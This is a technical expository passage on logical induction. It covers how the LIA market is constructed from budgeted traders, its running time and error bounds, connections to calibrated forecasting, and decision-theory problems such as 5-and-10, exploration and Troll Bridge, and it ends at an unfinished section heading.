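The factor depends on today's prices, which MarketMaker has not set yet, so Budgeter must write it as a formula. This is possible because b + W(H) depends only on past prices and is a known positive number. The formula then needs only multiplication, a minimum over finitely many cases and the safe reciprocal 1/max(1, x), all of which expressible features allow. Budgeter finds the plausible cases by checking truth tables against the finite set D_n.

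A budgeted trader is never worth less than −b in a plausible world. It makes the same trades as the original trader until the first day the factor falls below 1. On that day, its loss in each plausible world is at most the money it has left in that world. The original trader would have overspent in some plausible world, so Budgeter stops all trading from the next day on. The bound continues to hold because the holdings no longer change and no new worlds become plausible.

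If a trader exploits the market, its worth always stays above −b for some b. With a budget of b, Budgeter never interferes, so the budgeted version exploits the market too. A smaller budget can prevent this. The earlier trader buys one share of "1+1=2" every day at 50 cents, and the proof arrives on day 11. With a budget of $6, it trades freely and exploits the market. With a budget of $5, it reaches its limit on day 10, and Budgeter shuts it down on day 11. It keeps its ten shares but buys no more, so its total profit stays at $5.

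### One trader in place of all the others

TradingFirm gives every trader every budget, so no single budget has to be chosen. This requires a list of all efficiently computable traders, but no program can decide in general whether another program runs in polynomial time. TradingFirm therefore lists all pairs of a program and a polynomial. For the pair (M, f), it runs M on input n for at most f(n) steps. If M outputs a valid trading strategy for day n within that limit, the pair trades according to that strategy. Otherwise, it makes no trade that day.

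Every pair gives an efficiently computable trader, because the time limit is a polynomial in n. Every efficiently computable trader is also on the list, paired with each polynomial large enough to bound its running time. Many traders therefore appear more than once, but the repetition doesn't affect the construction.

Let Sᵏ be the kth trader on the list, except that it makes no trades before day k. TradingFirm's trade on day n is

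the sum, over all k and b, of 2^(−k−b) × (the trade of Sᵏ with a budget of b).

The weights add up to 1, and the sum reduces to a finite formula for TradingFirm's trade on day n. Only the first n traders are active that day. Since prices lie between 0 and 1, a program can also use the traders' formulas to calculate a whole number C that is larger than any loss these traders could have made so far. Budgets above C make no difference, so all versions of Sᵏ with those budgets make the same trade, with a combined weight of 2^(−k−C).

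The kth trader on the list has a total weight of 2⁻ᵏ if it has never come near a $1 loss. The earlier mixture's weights of ½ and ¼ follow from this rule if its two traders are the first and second on the list. If a trader's worth falls to −$1 in a plausible world, its $1 version stops and the trader's total weight halves. The weight halves again at −$2, at −$3, and so on.

Suppose the deductive process has proved φ. The first trader still buys 0.6 − V shares each day, the third buys 0.1 shares each day, and no other trader trades φ. At first the price satisfies ½(0.6 − V) + ⅛ × 0.1 = 0, which gives 62.5 cents. At that price the first trader is selling shares that are certain to pay $1, so it loses money every day.

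| Losses of the first trader | Its weight | Price of φ |
|---|---|---|
| Less than $1 | 1/2 | 62.5 cents |
| $1 to $2 | 1/4 | 65 cents |
| $2 to $3 | 1/8 | 70 cents |
| $3 to $4 | 1/16 | 80 cents |
| $4 or more | 1/32 | $1 |

If we ignore MarketMaker's small allowance, the price reaches $1 after about 220 days. MarketMaker does not use the proof. The price rises because Budgeter no longer counts the worlds in which φ is false, so it reduces the weight of the trader that sells φ but not of the one that buys it.

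The main result about TradingFirm is the dominance lemma: if any efficiently computable trader exploits a market, so does TradingFirm. To prove it, suppose that the kth trader exploits the market. Leaving out its trades before day k changes its worth by at most a fixed amount, so Sᵏ exploits the market as well, and so does Sᵏ with some budget b. All the other budgeted traders together can lose at most

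1 × ½ + 2 × ¼ + 3 × ⅛ + … = 2 dollars,

since a version with budget b can lose no more than b dollars. In every plausible world, therefore,

TradingFirm's worth ≥ 2^(−k−b) × (the worth of Sᵏ with budget b) − 2.

The right-hand side has no upper limit, so TradingFirm's worth has none either. All the versions together can never lose more than $2, so TradingFirm's worth is bounded below.

### LIA

On day n, LIA gives its own earlier prices to TradingFirm, which returns a formula for today's trade. It then gives this formula to MarketMaker, which returns today's prices:

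LIA_n = MarketMaker(TradingFirm(LIA_1, …, LIA_{n−1}), LIA_1, …, LIA_{n−1}).

TradingFirm needs only past prices to write its formula, so the definition is not circular. On day 1 the list of past prices is empty. Each day's prices appear in that day's formula as unknowns, and MarketMaker solves for them.

LIA is a logical inductor because no efficiently computable trader exploits its prices. If one did, TradingFirm would exploit them too, by the dominance lemma. But MarketMaker sets those prices so that TradingFirm can never gain more than $1 in any world, so TradingFirm does not exploit them.

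The two bounds also limit what any single trader can earn. Since TradingFirm's worth never exceeds $1, the worth of Sᵏ with budget b never exceeds 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. For the tenth trader with a budget of $6, the limit is $196,608. A trader far down the list may earn an enormous amount before the market adapts to it. Different orderings of the traders give different logical inductors. The searches make LIA extremely slow.

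### Which assumptions each step needs

The argument uses continuity only in MarketMaker, first to apply Brouwer's theorem and then to move from the fixed point to nearby rational prices. Budgeter and TradingFirm only have to preserve it. The obstacle posed by the sentence "my price is below 50 cents" had already come up in work on forecasting. Vovk and colleagues discuss a sequence, due to the statistician Philip Dawid, in which the next bit is 1 exactly when the forecast for it is below one half. No deterministic forecaster can be well calibrated on this sequence if calibration may be tested separately on forecasts below one half and on the rest. The forecasts that Vovk and colleagues construct approach one half and pass every continuous test. They add that a forecaster who randomises slightly can also pass tests with a sharp cutoff.

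Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that traders could also submit a range of acceptable trades at each price, as long as the ranges fit together without gaps. A trader might buy one share when the price is below 50 cents, sell one when it is above, and accept any trade between those two at exactly 50 cents. The market could then choose no trade at that price.

For the construction to be computable, a program must also be able to list the traders, compute D_n, and evaluate the traders' formulas at each candidate list of prices. MarketMaker's search must end too, which it does because a rational solution exists.

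The same construction works for any family of traders that a program can list, not only the polynomial-time ones. The bounds on Budgeter and the dominance lemma hold for any countable family, even if no program can list it. They don't extend to uncountable families, because we cannot give uncountably many traders positive weights with a finite sum. The family of all computable traders is countable, but no program can list it. For that family, the argument gives a market that none of the traders can exploit, but no program can compute that market.

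The proof also uses very little logic. LIA learns about arithmetic only from the sets D_n, which it uses only through Budgeter's truth tables. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that it could just as well receive messages such as "#92305 or #19666 is true", where each number stands for a sentence that the connectives do not break down further. If some of these numbers stood for bits in a webcam image, the same program would learn to predict the image along with the theorems.

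## Running time and rates of convergence

LIA computes each day's prices in finitely many steps, and its prices eventually become good. However, the computation is far too slow to be practical. LIA can produce surprisingly few bad prices, but no program can calculate in general on which day the last one will occur.

### How long a day takes

Garrabrant and colleagues call LIA's running time "underspecified" because it depends on the order in which LIA lists the traders and the rational numbers, and any computable order is allowed. If the first trader on the list has the time limit n¹⁰⁰, simulating that trader on day 2 may take 2¹⁰⁰ steps, or about 10³⁰. The deductive process can also be any computable one, so computing D_n may take arbitrarily long before LIA starts to set prices.

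Each of LIA's three parts adds to its running time. TradingFirm's formula has a separate term for every budget up to a number C that exceeds any amount the traders could have lost. An order to buy 2ⁿ shares can be written in about n binary digits, so C can be larger than 2ⁿ on day n, and the formula for day 100 may have more than 10³⁰ terms.

Budgeter has to find a trader's worst plausible world, which is difficult even when the theorems are simple. Suppose a trader has sold one share of each of k sentences, and D_n contains only theorems of the form "not both φ and ψ". The most the trader could owe is the size of the largest set of these sentences that can all be true together. Finding that size is the maximum independent set problem, which no program can solve in polynomial time unless P = NP.

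MarketMaker can check a candidate price list for k sentences with k calculations instead of 2ᵏ. It counts every world, including the inconsistent ones, so the trader's best world is the one that makes every sentence it buys true and every sentence it sells false. The search for a list that passes is the slow part. For five sentences, a grid of prices in steps of 1/1,024 has more than 10¹⁵ points, and the permitted gain halves every day. For one sentence, halving the interval from 0 to 1 ten times gives the same precision.

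Better programming could remove some of this waste, but it could not make the running time polynomial. Suppose that some program computed a logical inductor's day-n prices over Peano arithmetic in time polynomial in n. Let χ_n again be the sentence "the price of χ_n on day n is below 50 cents". Another program could then look up that price and write down whichever of χ_n and "not χ_n" is true, also in polynomial time. It would output a sequence of theorems, so by provability induction their day-n prices would have to tend to $1. But the prices of χ_n and "not χ_n" both tend to 50 cents, so a logical inductor's prices cannot be computed in polynomial time, even though each trader runs in polynomial time.

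Garrabrant and colleagues expect a tradeoff between the time it takes to compute each day's prices and the number of days prices take to converge, but they do not quantify it. The sparse market from *logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes* shows a crude version. Its day 4 is day 65,536 of the original market, so a price that settles on day 60,000 of the original settles by day 4 of the sparse one. However, computing day 4 of the sparse market takes as long as computing day 65,536 of the original.

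### How many errors

In LIA's market, the kth trader with a budget of b dollars is always worth less than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. If a trader earns a fixed amount from every error, this bound also limits the number of errors.

Take a sequence of theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … in which each φ_n enters the deductive process by day n + 1. Count it as an error if φ_n costs 90 cents or less on day n. Suppose that the twentieth trader on the list buys one share whenever there is an error, nothing at 91 cents or more, and a proportionate fraction in between. It earns at least 10 cents per error. Since it never has more than one unproved share, it can never be more than 91 cents down, and a budget of $1 does not restrict it. From day 20 on, the number of errors is therefore less than

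3 × 2²¹ / 0.1 = 62,914,560.

This bound of about 63 million is far from tight, because the trader could reinvest its profits, as the trader in the proof of unbiasedness from feedback does. Suppose it starts with $1 on day 20 and, at each error, buys as many shares as it has dollars. Every error then multiplies its wealth by at least 1.1. After m errors its profit is at least 1.1ᵐ − 1 dollars, which must be less than 3 × 2²¹, so m is at most 164.

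| Trader's place on the list | Error limit, one share at a time | Error limit, reinvesting |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | about 63 million | 164 |
| 100 | about 8 × 10³¹ | 746 |
| 1,000 | a number with 303 digits | 7,291 |

With reinvestment, the limit on errors grows roughly in proportion to the trader's place on the list instead of doubling with each place. A place as early as twentieth is optimistic, though. If the list is ordered by program length, a program of only 20 bits may be in about millionth place, where the limit is about 7.3 million errors.

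Much of that number comes from the weights 2⁻ᵏ, which are chosen only for convenience. The proof works for any computable positive weights that add up to at most 1, such as 1/(k(k + 1)). With those weights, the millionth trader with a budget of $1 is worth less than about 6 × 10¹² dollars, and the reinvesting version can profit from at most 308 errors.

All these limits assume that proofs arrive by the next day. If φ_n is proved only on day 2n, a trader that puts all its money into each bet can bet only on days 20, 40, 80, and so on. The limit of 164 then applies only to errors on those days, and a market that made an error every day would not exceed it until day 20 × 2¹⁶⁴, a 51-digit number. If the proof takes until day 2ⁿ, the second bet comes on day 1,048,576 and the third on a day whose number has more than 300,000 digits. Spreading the money over several bets would catch more errors,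 but every trader with a limited budget eventually has to wait for proofs.

### When the errors stop

Knowing the maximum number of errors is not enough to determine when the last one will happen. For example, a forecaster who predicts every day that a certain program will not halt the next day makes at most one mistake. But no computable function of the program gives a day by which any mistake must have happened, since such a function would solve the halting problem.

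Garrabrant and colleagues prove a similar result for every logical inductor over a consistent theory Γ that can represent computable functions. Suppose a function f assigns a day to every sentence φ and every ε > 0, and the price of φ stays above 1 − ε after that day if Γ proves φ. Then f is not computable.

To prove this, suppose that f were computable. We could then decide whether Γ proves any given sentence φ by running two searches side by side:

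- one looks for a proof of φ;
- the other looks for whole numbers b and n such that n is later than f(φ, 1/b) but the price of φ on day n is at most 1 − 1/b.

If Γ proves φ, the first search succeeds and, by the definition of f, the second cannot. If Γ does not prove φ, the first search never succeeds. But non-dogmatism keeps the limiting price of φ below $1, so for a large enough b the price eventually stays below 1 − 1/b, and the second search succeeds. One of the searches always ends and gives the right answer. This is impossible, because no program can decide which sentences Γ proves.

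The result shows that no single method works for all sentences. For any one theorem and any one ε, some day works, and a program could print it. Speeding up the market by skipping days would not help, because the argument applies to every computable market that meets the criterion.

The obstacle is that no computable function bounds the length of a theorem's shortest proof. If one did, we could decide provability by checking every proof up to that length. A more informative question is how long the price takes to settle *after* the proof arrives, and this delay can be zero. We can restrict MarketMaker's search to weighted averages of plausible worlds and include every sentence of D_n in its price list. Every plausible world makes the sentences in D_n true, so each of them has a price of exactly $1 from the day it enters the deductive process. Brouwer's theorem also applies to this smaller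 set of price lists, and it yields prices at which the trader gains nothing in any plausible world, which is enough to satisfy the criterion.

The modified market needs harder computations to achieve this, since it must determine which combinations of truth values are still plausible. Prediction markets that sell shares in logical combinations of events have a related difficulty. According to *Efficiency of Constant Log Utility Market Makers* (Papireddygari, Wang and colleagues, 2025), setting prices is #P-hard for the best-known automated market maker, which means it is at least as hard as counting the rows of a truth table that make a formula true. That market maker has to give exact prices from the start, whereas a logical inductor's prices may be inconsistent for a while.

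Rates of convergence matter for proposed uses of logical inductors. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) considers a program that meets an unfamiliar program and must estimate how likely it is to cooperate before having a proof either way. Levine offers logical induction as one precise account of such estimates. But if the program has to act on day 50, the theorems about timely learning do not guarantee it a good estimate by then.

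### Fixed points are hard to find

MarketMaker's search would be slow in general even with a better method than brute force. Let g be a continuous map from the cube of price lists to itself, built from the operations that expressible features allow. Suppose MarketMaker faces a trader that, at prices V, buys g(V) − V shares, coordinate by coordinate. If this trader buys t shares of φ at price v, then t is at most 1 − v, because g never exceeds 1. If φ is true, the trader gains t(1 − v) on it, which is at least t². The same bound holds for sales if φ is false. MarketMaker keeps the total gain to at most 2⁻ⁿ in every world, so t is at most 2^(−n/2). On day 20, MarketMaker has therefore found a point that g moves by less than a thousandth in each coordinate.

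A Nash equilibrium of a game is a set of strategies, possibly randomised, from which no player gains by switching alone. Such equilibria can be written as fixed points of maps like g. PPAD is the class of problems that reduce to finding an equilibrium of a two-player game, and most computer scientists believe that some of these problems have no polynomial-time solution. A MarketMaker that was fast for every trader would solve all of them quickly. This does not show that TradingFirm's trades are hard cases, since LIA never runs MarketMaker on a single arbitrary trader.

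Hazan and Kakade (2012), in *(weak) Calibration is Computationally Hard*, found the same obstacle in forecasting. They use a forecaster to find equilibria of two-player games. In each round, the forecaster predicts both players' moves, and a program then draws each player's move from a slightly smoothed best reply to that prediction. If the forecaster is well calibrated, its predictions must often be close to the distribution the moves are drawn from. The players are then in approximate equilibrium, because each is nearly best-replying to the other. So if a deterministic forecaster could achieve good calibration in time polynomial in the number of outcomes and the required precision 1/ε, a randomised program could solve every PPAD problem in polynomial time.

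Randomisation might avoid Hazan and Kakade's result. *High dimensional online calibration in polynomial time* (2025) points out that the result depends on the forecaster being deterministic, and on a precision that becomes finer as the number of outcomes grows. Garrabrant and colleagues briefly suggest a randomised variant of their framework, in which traders never see the prices but sample a truth value for each sentence with the probability the market assigns it. The market would then have to avoid exploitation with probability 1. Garrabrant and colleagues do not work out whether this would make prices easier to compute.

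### What carries over from calibrated forecasting

Research on forecasting gives explicit rates for deterministic methods when the forecasts only have to pass continuous tests. In slides on calibration, Hart (2015) lists two cases in which nobody can guarantee classical calibration: the forecaster is deterministic, or the forecast is leaked before the outcome is decided. Both apply to a logical inductor, since it is a deterministic program and the truth of χ_n depends on the price the inductor assigns to it.

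One measure based on continuous tests is the smooth calibration error. After T forecasts p_t with outcomes x_t, each 0 or 1, it is the largest value of

f(p₁)(x₁ − p₁) + … + f(p_T)(x_T − p_T)

over all functions f with values between −1 and 1 that change by no more than their input does. If we read f(p) as the number of shares a trader buys at price p, this is the largest profit of any trader whose order depends only, and gradually, on the current price.

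*A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (Ji and Gu, 2026) proves that an opponent who chooses the outcomes can force every forecaster to have an expected smooth calibration error of at least (9/155)√T over T forecasts. Fair coin flips are not enough to force this error, because a forecaster can correct past errors by slightly adjusting later forecasts. The opponent makes such corrections harder by making 1 more likely when outcomes have so far exceeded the forecasts. The rate √T is the best possible up to a constant factor. Ji and Gu cite an explicit deterministic forecaster that, on every sequence, is within a total distance of 2√T + 1 of perfectly calibrated forecasts. Over a million forecasts, the opponent can force an expected error of at least about 58, while this forecaster's total distance is at most 2,001, or about 0.2 percentage points per forecast. The limit of 164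 errors does not conflict with this lower bound, because it concerns sentences that all turn out to be true.

Defensive forecasting is also fast. The version that Perdomo and Recht describe takes a list of d continuous functions of the forecast and other known facts, which we can think of as d traders. It scores a possible forecast by adding up how much the past errors would favour the traders' orders at that forecast, and it uses repeated halving to find a forecast with a score of zero. The work per round is roughly proportional to d. With a thousand traders that each buy or sell at most one share per round, no trader can average more than about 3.2 cents of profit per round over a million rounds.

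These guarantees would apply to a logical inductor only if it priced one sentence at a time and learned whether each was true before pricing the next. The method also starts with a finite list of traders, whereas a logical inductor must avoid exploitation by infinitely many. Most importantly, the method gives no rate for the case that makes logical induction interesting, in which prices become accurate long before the sentences are proved or disproved.

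An efficient version of logical induction would therefore have to be more limited. The mildest change is to admit only weaker traders. Garrabrant and colleagues mention linear-time traders, and a market that only has to withstand those might run in polynomial time. *Oracle Induction Proofs* goes further, using an adjustable limit on the traders' running time and replacing arithmetic with Boolean formulas about strings of bits. Restricting the theorems can also help. If each theorem links only sentences within one small group, a program can find a trader's worst plausible debt by checking the groups separately.

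Neither change removes the fixed-point search, because one trader's orders may depend on the price of every sentence. We could avoid the search by pricing the day's sentences one after another, with each order depending only on the price being set and the prices already fixed. Bisection would then be enough to find each price. But a trader could no longer make its order for the first sentence depend on the price of the last, as it does when it buys the cheaper of two equivalent sentences and sells the other. The proof of affine coherence uses trades of this kind, so it would need a new argument.

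## Making decisions with a logical inductor

A logical inductor prices sentences but doesn't choose actions. The obvious way to build an agent around one is to have the agent use the inductor's prices each day to estimate the payoff of each action, conditional on taking it, and then take the action with the highest estimate. Philosophers call this rule evidential decision theory because it treats the action as evidence about the world. The estimates are computed from conditional prices, where the price of φ given ψ is the price of "φ and ψ" divided by the price of ψ.

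### Five dollars or ten

In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant (2017) applies the rule to an easy choice. Each day the agent takes either $5 or $10, and its payoff is the amount it takes. It takes the $5 if its expected payoff given that it takes the $5 is higher than its expected payoff given that it takes the $10. Otherwise it takes the $10. Garrabrant argues that with some logical inductors this agent ends up always taking the $5.

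Suppose one very rich trader uses its bets to keep the expected payoff at $5 given that the agent takes the $5, and near zero given that it takes the $10. The agent then takes the $5. The trader's bets about the $5 were accurate, and its bets about the $10 lose no money because a conditional bet is void when its condition fails. The trader can therefore repeat these bets every day.

Other traders gain very little by correcting the price. Since the agent never takes the 10, the price of "the agent takes the 10" tends to zero. The sentence "the agent takes the 10 and gets $10" is equivalent to it, so a trader can sell a share of the first, buy a share of the second and keep the difference, which also tends to zero. In the table, market prices imply that if the agent takes the 10, it has a 5 percent chance of getting $10 and otherwise gets nothing, so the conditional expected payoff is 50 cents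 in every row.

| Price of "takes the 10" | Price of "takes the 10 and gets $10" | Conditional probability | Profit per pair of shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | 0.5 cents | 5% | 9.5 cents |
| 0.1 cents | 0.005 cents | 5% | 0.095 cents |
| 0.001 cents | 0.00005 cents | 5% | 0.00095 cents |

Affine coherence forces the profit to tend to zero, but it can do so while the conditional probability stays at 5 percent.

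Alex Appel describes a gap in this argument in *passing troll bridge*. Once the deductive process has established that taking the 10 yields $10, the trade in the table has no risk in any plausible world, so LIA's Budgeter does not limit it, however large it is. A trader with little wealth can then order as many shares as it can write a number for, and so overwhelm the rich trader. Garrabrant's construction therefore fails if the proof arrives early enough. Appel still suspects that a suitable ordering of proofs could steer any logical inductor towards either choice, but does not prove it.

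In a comment on Garrabrant's post, Sam Eisenstat suggests making the prices respect the logical connectives and giving every proved sentence a price of $1. The two sentences in the table then have the same price, and the agent takes the 10. But this helps only if the agent can prove what each action yields, and the logical inductor was meant to handle decisions where it can't.

### Suppositions that contradict the axioms

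The agent is a program, so if it takes the $5, Peano arithmetic refutes "the agent takes the $10" just as it refutes 1=2. Asking what the agent would get if it took the $10 is then asking what would follow from an impossible claim, which philosophers call a counterpossible. Most people would say the correct answer is $10, but the logical induction criterion does not require the market to find it.

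By theorem, prices conditional on ψ form a logical inductor over Γ plus ψ, but this places no constraint on those prices if Γ refutes ψ. The enlarged theory is then inconsistent, so every market meets the criterion.

The other theorems guarantee that errors in ordinary prices tend to zero, but a conditional price divides those errors by the price of the condition. *Musings on Exploration* gives this as the reason conditional probabilities become unreliable for rare events. If the price of "φ and ψ" is off by a tenth of a cent and ψ costs 10 cents, the conditional price is off by 1 cent. If ψ costs a fifth of a cent, the conditional price is off by 50 cents.

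### Exploration and its costs

We can stop the price of the condition from falling to zero by making the agent occasionally take each action. In Garrabrant's version, the market's prices determine when this happens. If the price of "the agent takes the 5" is below some small ε, the agent takes the 5, and the same rule applies to the 10. Otherwise it compares expected payoffs as before.

Once the agent prefers the 10, the sentence "the agent takes the 5" is true exactly when the sentence's price is below ε. It behaves like the sentence "my price is below 80 cents", with ε as the threshold, so its price tends to ε and traders cannot predict on which days it will be true. Errors in the conditional prices are now at most 1/ε times the errors in ordinary prices, so they tend to zero too. Garrabrant concludes that the agent learns to take the 10, and that the fraction of days on which it takes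 the 5 keeps returning to ε or less.

An agent that explores 1 percent of the time makes about ten deliberate mistakes in a thousand decisions, and one of them could be fatal. Garrabrant considers it a more serious problem that an action's consequences may depend on whether the agent took it because it looked best or because the exploration rule required it. This is especially likely if someone is trying to predict the agent.

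To show this, Garrabrant adds a bonus of $100 times the market's price for "the agent takes the 5". This is a form of Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor rewards people it expects to turn down a smaller prize. With ε at 1 percent, the payoffs are as follows.

| The agent's habit | Price of "takes the 5" | Payoff on an ordinary day | Payoff when it explores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the 5 | 99 cents | $5 + $99 = $104 | $10 + $99 = $109 |
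| Takes the 10 | 1 cent | $10 + $1 = $11 | $5 + $1 = $6 |

The market cannot predict when the agent will explore, so the bonus is the same whether or not it explores. Whatever the agent usually does, it finds that taking the 10 pays $5 more. It learns to take the 10 and earns about $11 a day instead of $104. For the same reason, such an agent learns to defect in a prisoner's dilemma against an equally powerful program trying to imitate it.

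A better predictor would remove this difficulty, but not Garrabrant's other obstacle. Suppose the agent sees a random bit b before choosing, but the predictor does not. If b is 1, the agent gets a bonus of $100 times the probability that it would have taken the 5 if b had been 0. The best policy is to take the 5 when b is 0 and the 10 when b is 1, which pays $5 or $110 with equal probability, or $57.50 on average. But when b is 0, the agent gets no bonus, so it prefers the 10. When b is 1, it can no longer affect what it would have done if b had been 0, so it takes the 10 again. It therefore earns only $10 in either case.

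A Bayesian agent could avoid this by using its prior, the probabilities it had before seeing b, to choose a whole policy. Garrabrant did not know how to do the same with a logical inductor, which has no comparable prior. An agent that foresaw the problem would want to rewrite itself before learning b, so the problem also matters for whether an agent would approve of a successor like itself.

### Troll Bridge

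Exploration also leaves an agent open to a problem that Abram Demski describes in *Troll Bridge*, crediting the results to Eisenstat. An agent gets 10 if it crosses a bridge safely and 0 if it doesn't cross. If it crosses for a bad reason, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10.

In one version, the agent's probabilities respect every proof. It crosses if it gives crossing probability 0, a device that keeps it from ever being certain that it won't cross. Otherwise, it crosses only if it expects to gain by it. The troll counts the probability-0 rule as a bad reason. Let C be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". The agent's theory can prove the following:

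1. If C is provable, the agent expects −10 from crossing and so prefers to stay.
2. If it crosses anyway, the probability-0 rule must have made it cross.
3. The troll then blows up the bridge, so C is true.

The theory thus proves "if C is provable, then C", so by Löb's theorem it also proves C. The agent becomes certain that crossing would set off the explosion, and it never crosses. It would refuse even if the explosion lowered its score by only a millionth of a point, because the argument doesn't depend on the size of the loss.

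One reader replied that the reasoning seems sane, because an agent that could prove that crossing is a good idea would have proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent agent can do. Demski answered with an example from chess. A player considering a move should work out where it leads without assuming "I would have to be mad to play this, so my later moves will be terrible too". Otherwise, the player may reject a good move only because it looks mad, when it looks mad only because the player always rejects it.

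Demski claims that if the troll punishes exploration, an exploring agent with a logical inductor may cross safely for a long time, then find the proof and stop. He leaves out the proof of this claim, and *passing troll bridge* shows that the outcome depends on details of the market. Appel sets the payoffs at 1 for crossing, 0.5 for staying and 0 for an explosion, and adds a rich trader who bets on a safe crossing whenever the market's expected payoff from crossing falls below about 0.51. This trader makes money because nearly all crossings are safe. In the standard algorithm, however, a proof of C would let other traders bet against the rich trader without limit.

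Appel therefore changes Budgeter so that the number of shares a trader can trade depends on the money it has left, even when the trade looks riskless. A proof of C then does not necessarily stop the agent from crossing, so C no longer follows from "C is provable". The argument that the agent keeps crossing assumes that news of safe and unsafe crossings arrives without bias. It also relies on a result about gamblers' ruin that Appel expects to hold but does not prove. The altered market is not a logical inductor, because some polynomial-time traders can exploit it, but Appel finds that it still has all the good properties proved in the 2016 paper.

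In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski asks instead for an agent that crosses the bridge while fully respecting logic, so that a proved sentence gets probability 1. He notes that an agent can easily be made to cross by giving it a separate account of what each action would lead to, rather than having it rely on conditional probabilities. The agent then needs some way to learn that account. An early proposal, *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals*, would reward traders for predicting what would happen under each possible action. But the agent takes only one action each day, so it cannot simply observe the results of the others.

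### Choosing among models of the environment

Asymptotic decision theory, which dates from late 2016, replaces conditional prices with a finite list of models. Each model is a function that takes a policy and returns a payoff, possibly at random. Every day the agent uses a logical inductor to do three things:

- It puts itself into each model and rejects the model if the expected payoff differs from the payoff it really expects.
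- It finds the best policy in each remaining model.
- It follows the best policy from the model that promises the most.

If that model is too optimistic, the agent's real payoff is lower than predicted and the model eventually fails the check, so the agent needs no random exploration. The agent can also do well in the problem with the $100 bonus. One of its models might substitute the policy "always take the 5" for both the agent and the agent that the market is predicting. That model predicts a payoff of $105, and if the agent adopts it, the market learns to expect the 5 and the agent receives the $105.

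The method can go wrong when the agent meets a copy of itself. In a game of chicken, suppose swerving has utility 0.8, going straight has utility 1 if the other driver swerves, and a crash has utility 0. In one model, both drivers follow the same policy. The best policy under this model is to swerve 90 percent of the time, which gives an expected utility of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.81. In a second model, only the agent's own policy changes and the other driver's is fixed. The two copies can settle on using the second model 10 percent of the time, when both go straight and crash. The agent expects 0.81 under either model but gets an average of only 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729.

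*When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* (2018) adds a check that removes the second model. The check compares a policy's payoff in the model with the payoff the model gives the agent itself when it adopts that policy. For "go straight", these payoffs are 0.81 and 0. The check then multiplies the difference by the probability that the agent adopts the policy, so unreliable conditional prices for rare choices do no harm.

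The post then proves that if a list contains a model that passes both checks, and the inductor's expected payoffs are accurate on average, the agent's average shortfall compared with an agent that optimises for that model alone tends to zero. But it is hard to guarantee that even an accurate model passes the checks, and the proof does not extend to a list that grows over time. An infinite list would be dangerous for an optimistic agent. If the nth model predicts that a button gives n electric shocks and then rewards forever, then after any number of shocks some model still predicts that the next press will be better.

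### Testing promises instead of pricing sentences

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, avoid the question of what untaken actions would have led to. On day t their agent chooses from a finite set of options, estimates the reward it will get, and receives a reward r_t between 0 and 1. The theory assigns no reward to the other options. A hypothesis is a rule that recommends an option each day and promises a reward. The agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

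- Its estimates do not exceed its rewards on average in the limit.
- Suppose a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate on infinitely many days. Then there must be a set of test days, on which the agent does what the hypothesis recommends, such that the sum of (reward − promise) over the tests so far tends to −∞ along the days when the hypothesis outpromises the agent.

The agent may therefore keep ignoring a high promise only if it has tested the hypothesis and found that it doesn't deliver.

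Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent by having it hold an auction every day. Each hypothesis bids its promise or its current wealth, whichever is lower. The agent follows the highest bidder and uses the bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, for example 1/(t × i²) on day t for the ith hypothesis. The total allowance per day shrinks to zero, but each hypothesis receives an unlimited amount in the long run.

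Suppose the agent again chooses between $5 and $10, which we count as rewards of 0.5 and 1. The first hypothesis recommends taking the $5 and promises 0.5, and the second recommends taking the $10 and promises 1. Both start with nothing, and the first hypothesis wins the tie in the first round.

| Day | Bid for the 5 | Bid for the 10 | The agent takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | $5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | $5 |
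| 3 | 0.5 | 0.375 | $5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.458 | $5 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.521 | $10 |
| 6 and later | 0.5 | 1 | $10 |

Suppose a third hypothesis recommends the 5 but promises 1. Once the honest bid for the 10 has reached 1, the third hypothesis can win only by also bidding 1, and it loses 0.5 each time it wins. Its allowances over the first million days add up to about 1.6, enough for about three such losses. An agent that explored 1 percent of the time would make about 10,000 bad choices over the same period.

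The auction also takes far less computation than LIA, because it needs no fixed point. If every hypothesis runs in time proportional to g(t), the agent needs time proportional to g(t) × q(t), where q can grow as slowly as we like, provided the agent can compute it quickly. The agent needs some extra time because otherwise a hypothesis could compute the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise 1. That hypothesis would outpromise the agent whenever the agent's estimate was below 1, but the agent would never test it.

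Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if some option yields a reward of at least L_t whenever the agent takes it, and an efficient program can identify the option and compute L_t, then the agent's average reward is at least the average of L_t in the limit. A hypothesis that recommends this option and estimates its reward as L_t never overestimates the reward, so the agent can reject it only finitely often. The agent therefore learns to turn down the small sure prize in the standard Newcomb's problem and so get the larger one. The lower bound must also hold on days when the agent is testing hypotheses, so the result does not cover a predictor that fails to foresee the tests. A similar result covers options with unpredictable rewards. Suppose the reward is the 2^t-th binary digit of π for one option and a known amount x for the other. If the digits are unpredictable to the agent, it learns to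 choose the digit when x is below ½ and the known amount when x is above ½.

A more common standard for learning agents is low regret, which means doing nearly as well as the agent would have done by following any one hypothesis throughout. Oesterheld and colleagues reject this standard because meeting it can require randomisation and because it can favour the wrong choice. In their example, an agent that always takes one action earns 0.75 but has a regret of 0.25, because the other action would have earned 1. An agent that always takes the other action has no regret but earns only 0.25.

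Because the theory doesn't assign prices to sentences, it loses much of what makes logical inductors useful. We can't ask the agent how likely Goldbach's conjecture is, or expect its estimates for φ and "not φ" to add up to 1. The theory's guarantees are about average rewards, whereas provability induction applies to every sufficiently late day. The agent also learns to maximise only the current day's reward, regardless of the effect on later choices. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a modified criterion could restore the coherence of logical inductors. They also conjecture that a logical inductor combined with pseudorandom choices could be used to build an agent that meets their criterion.

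### Games against other agents

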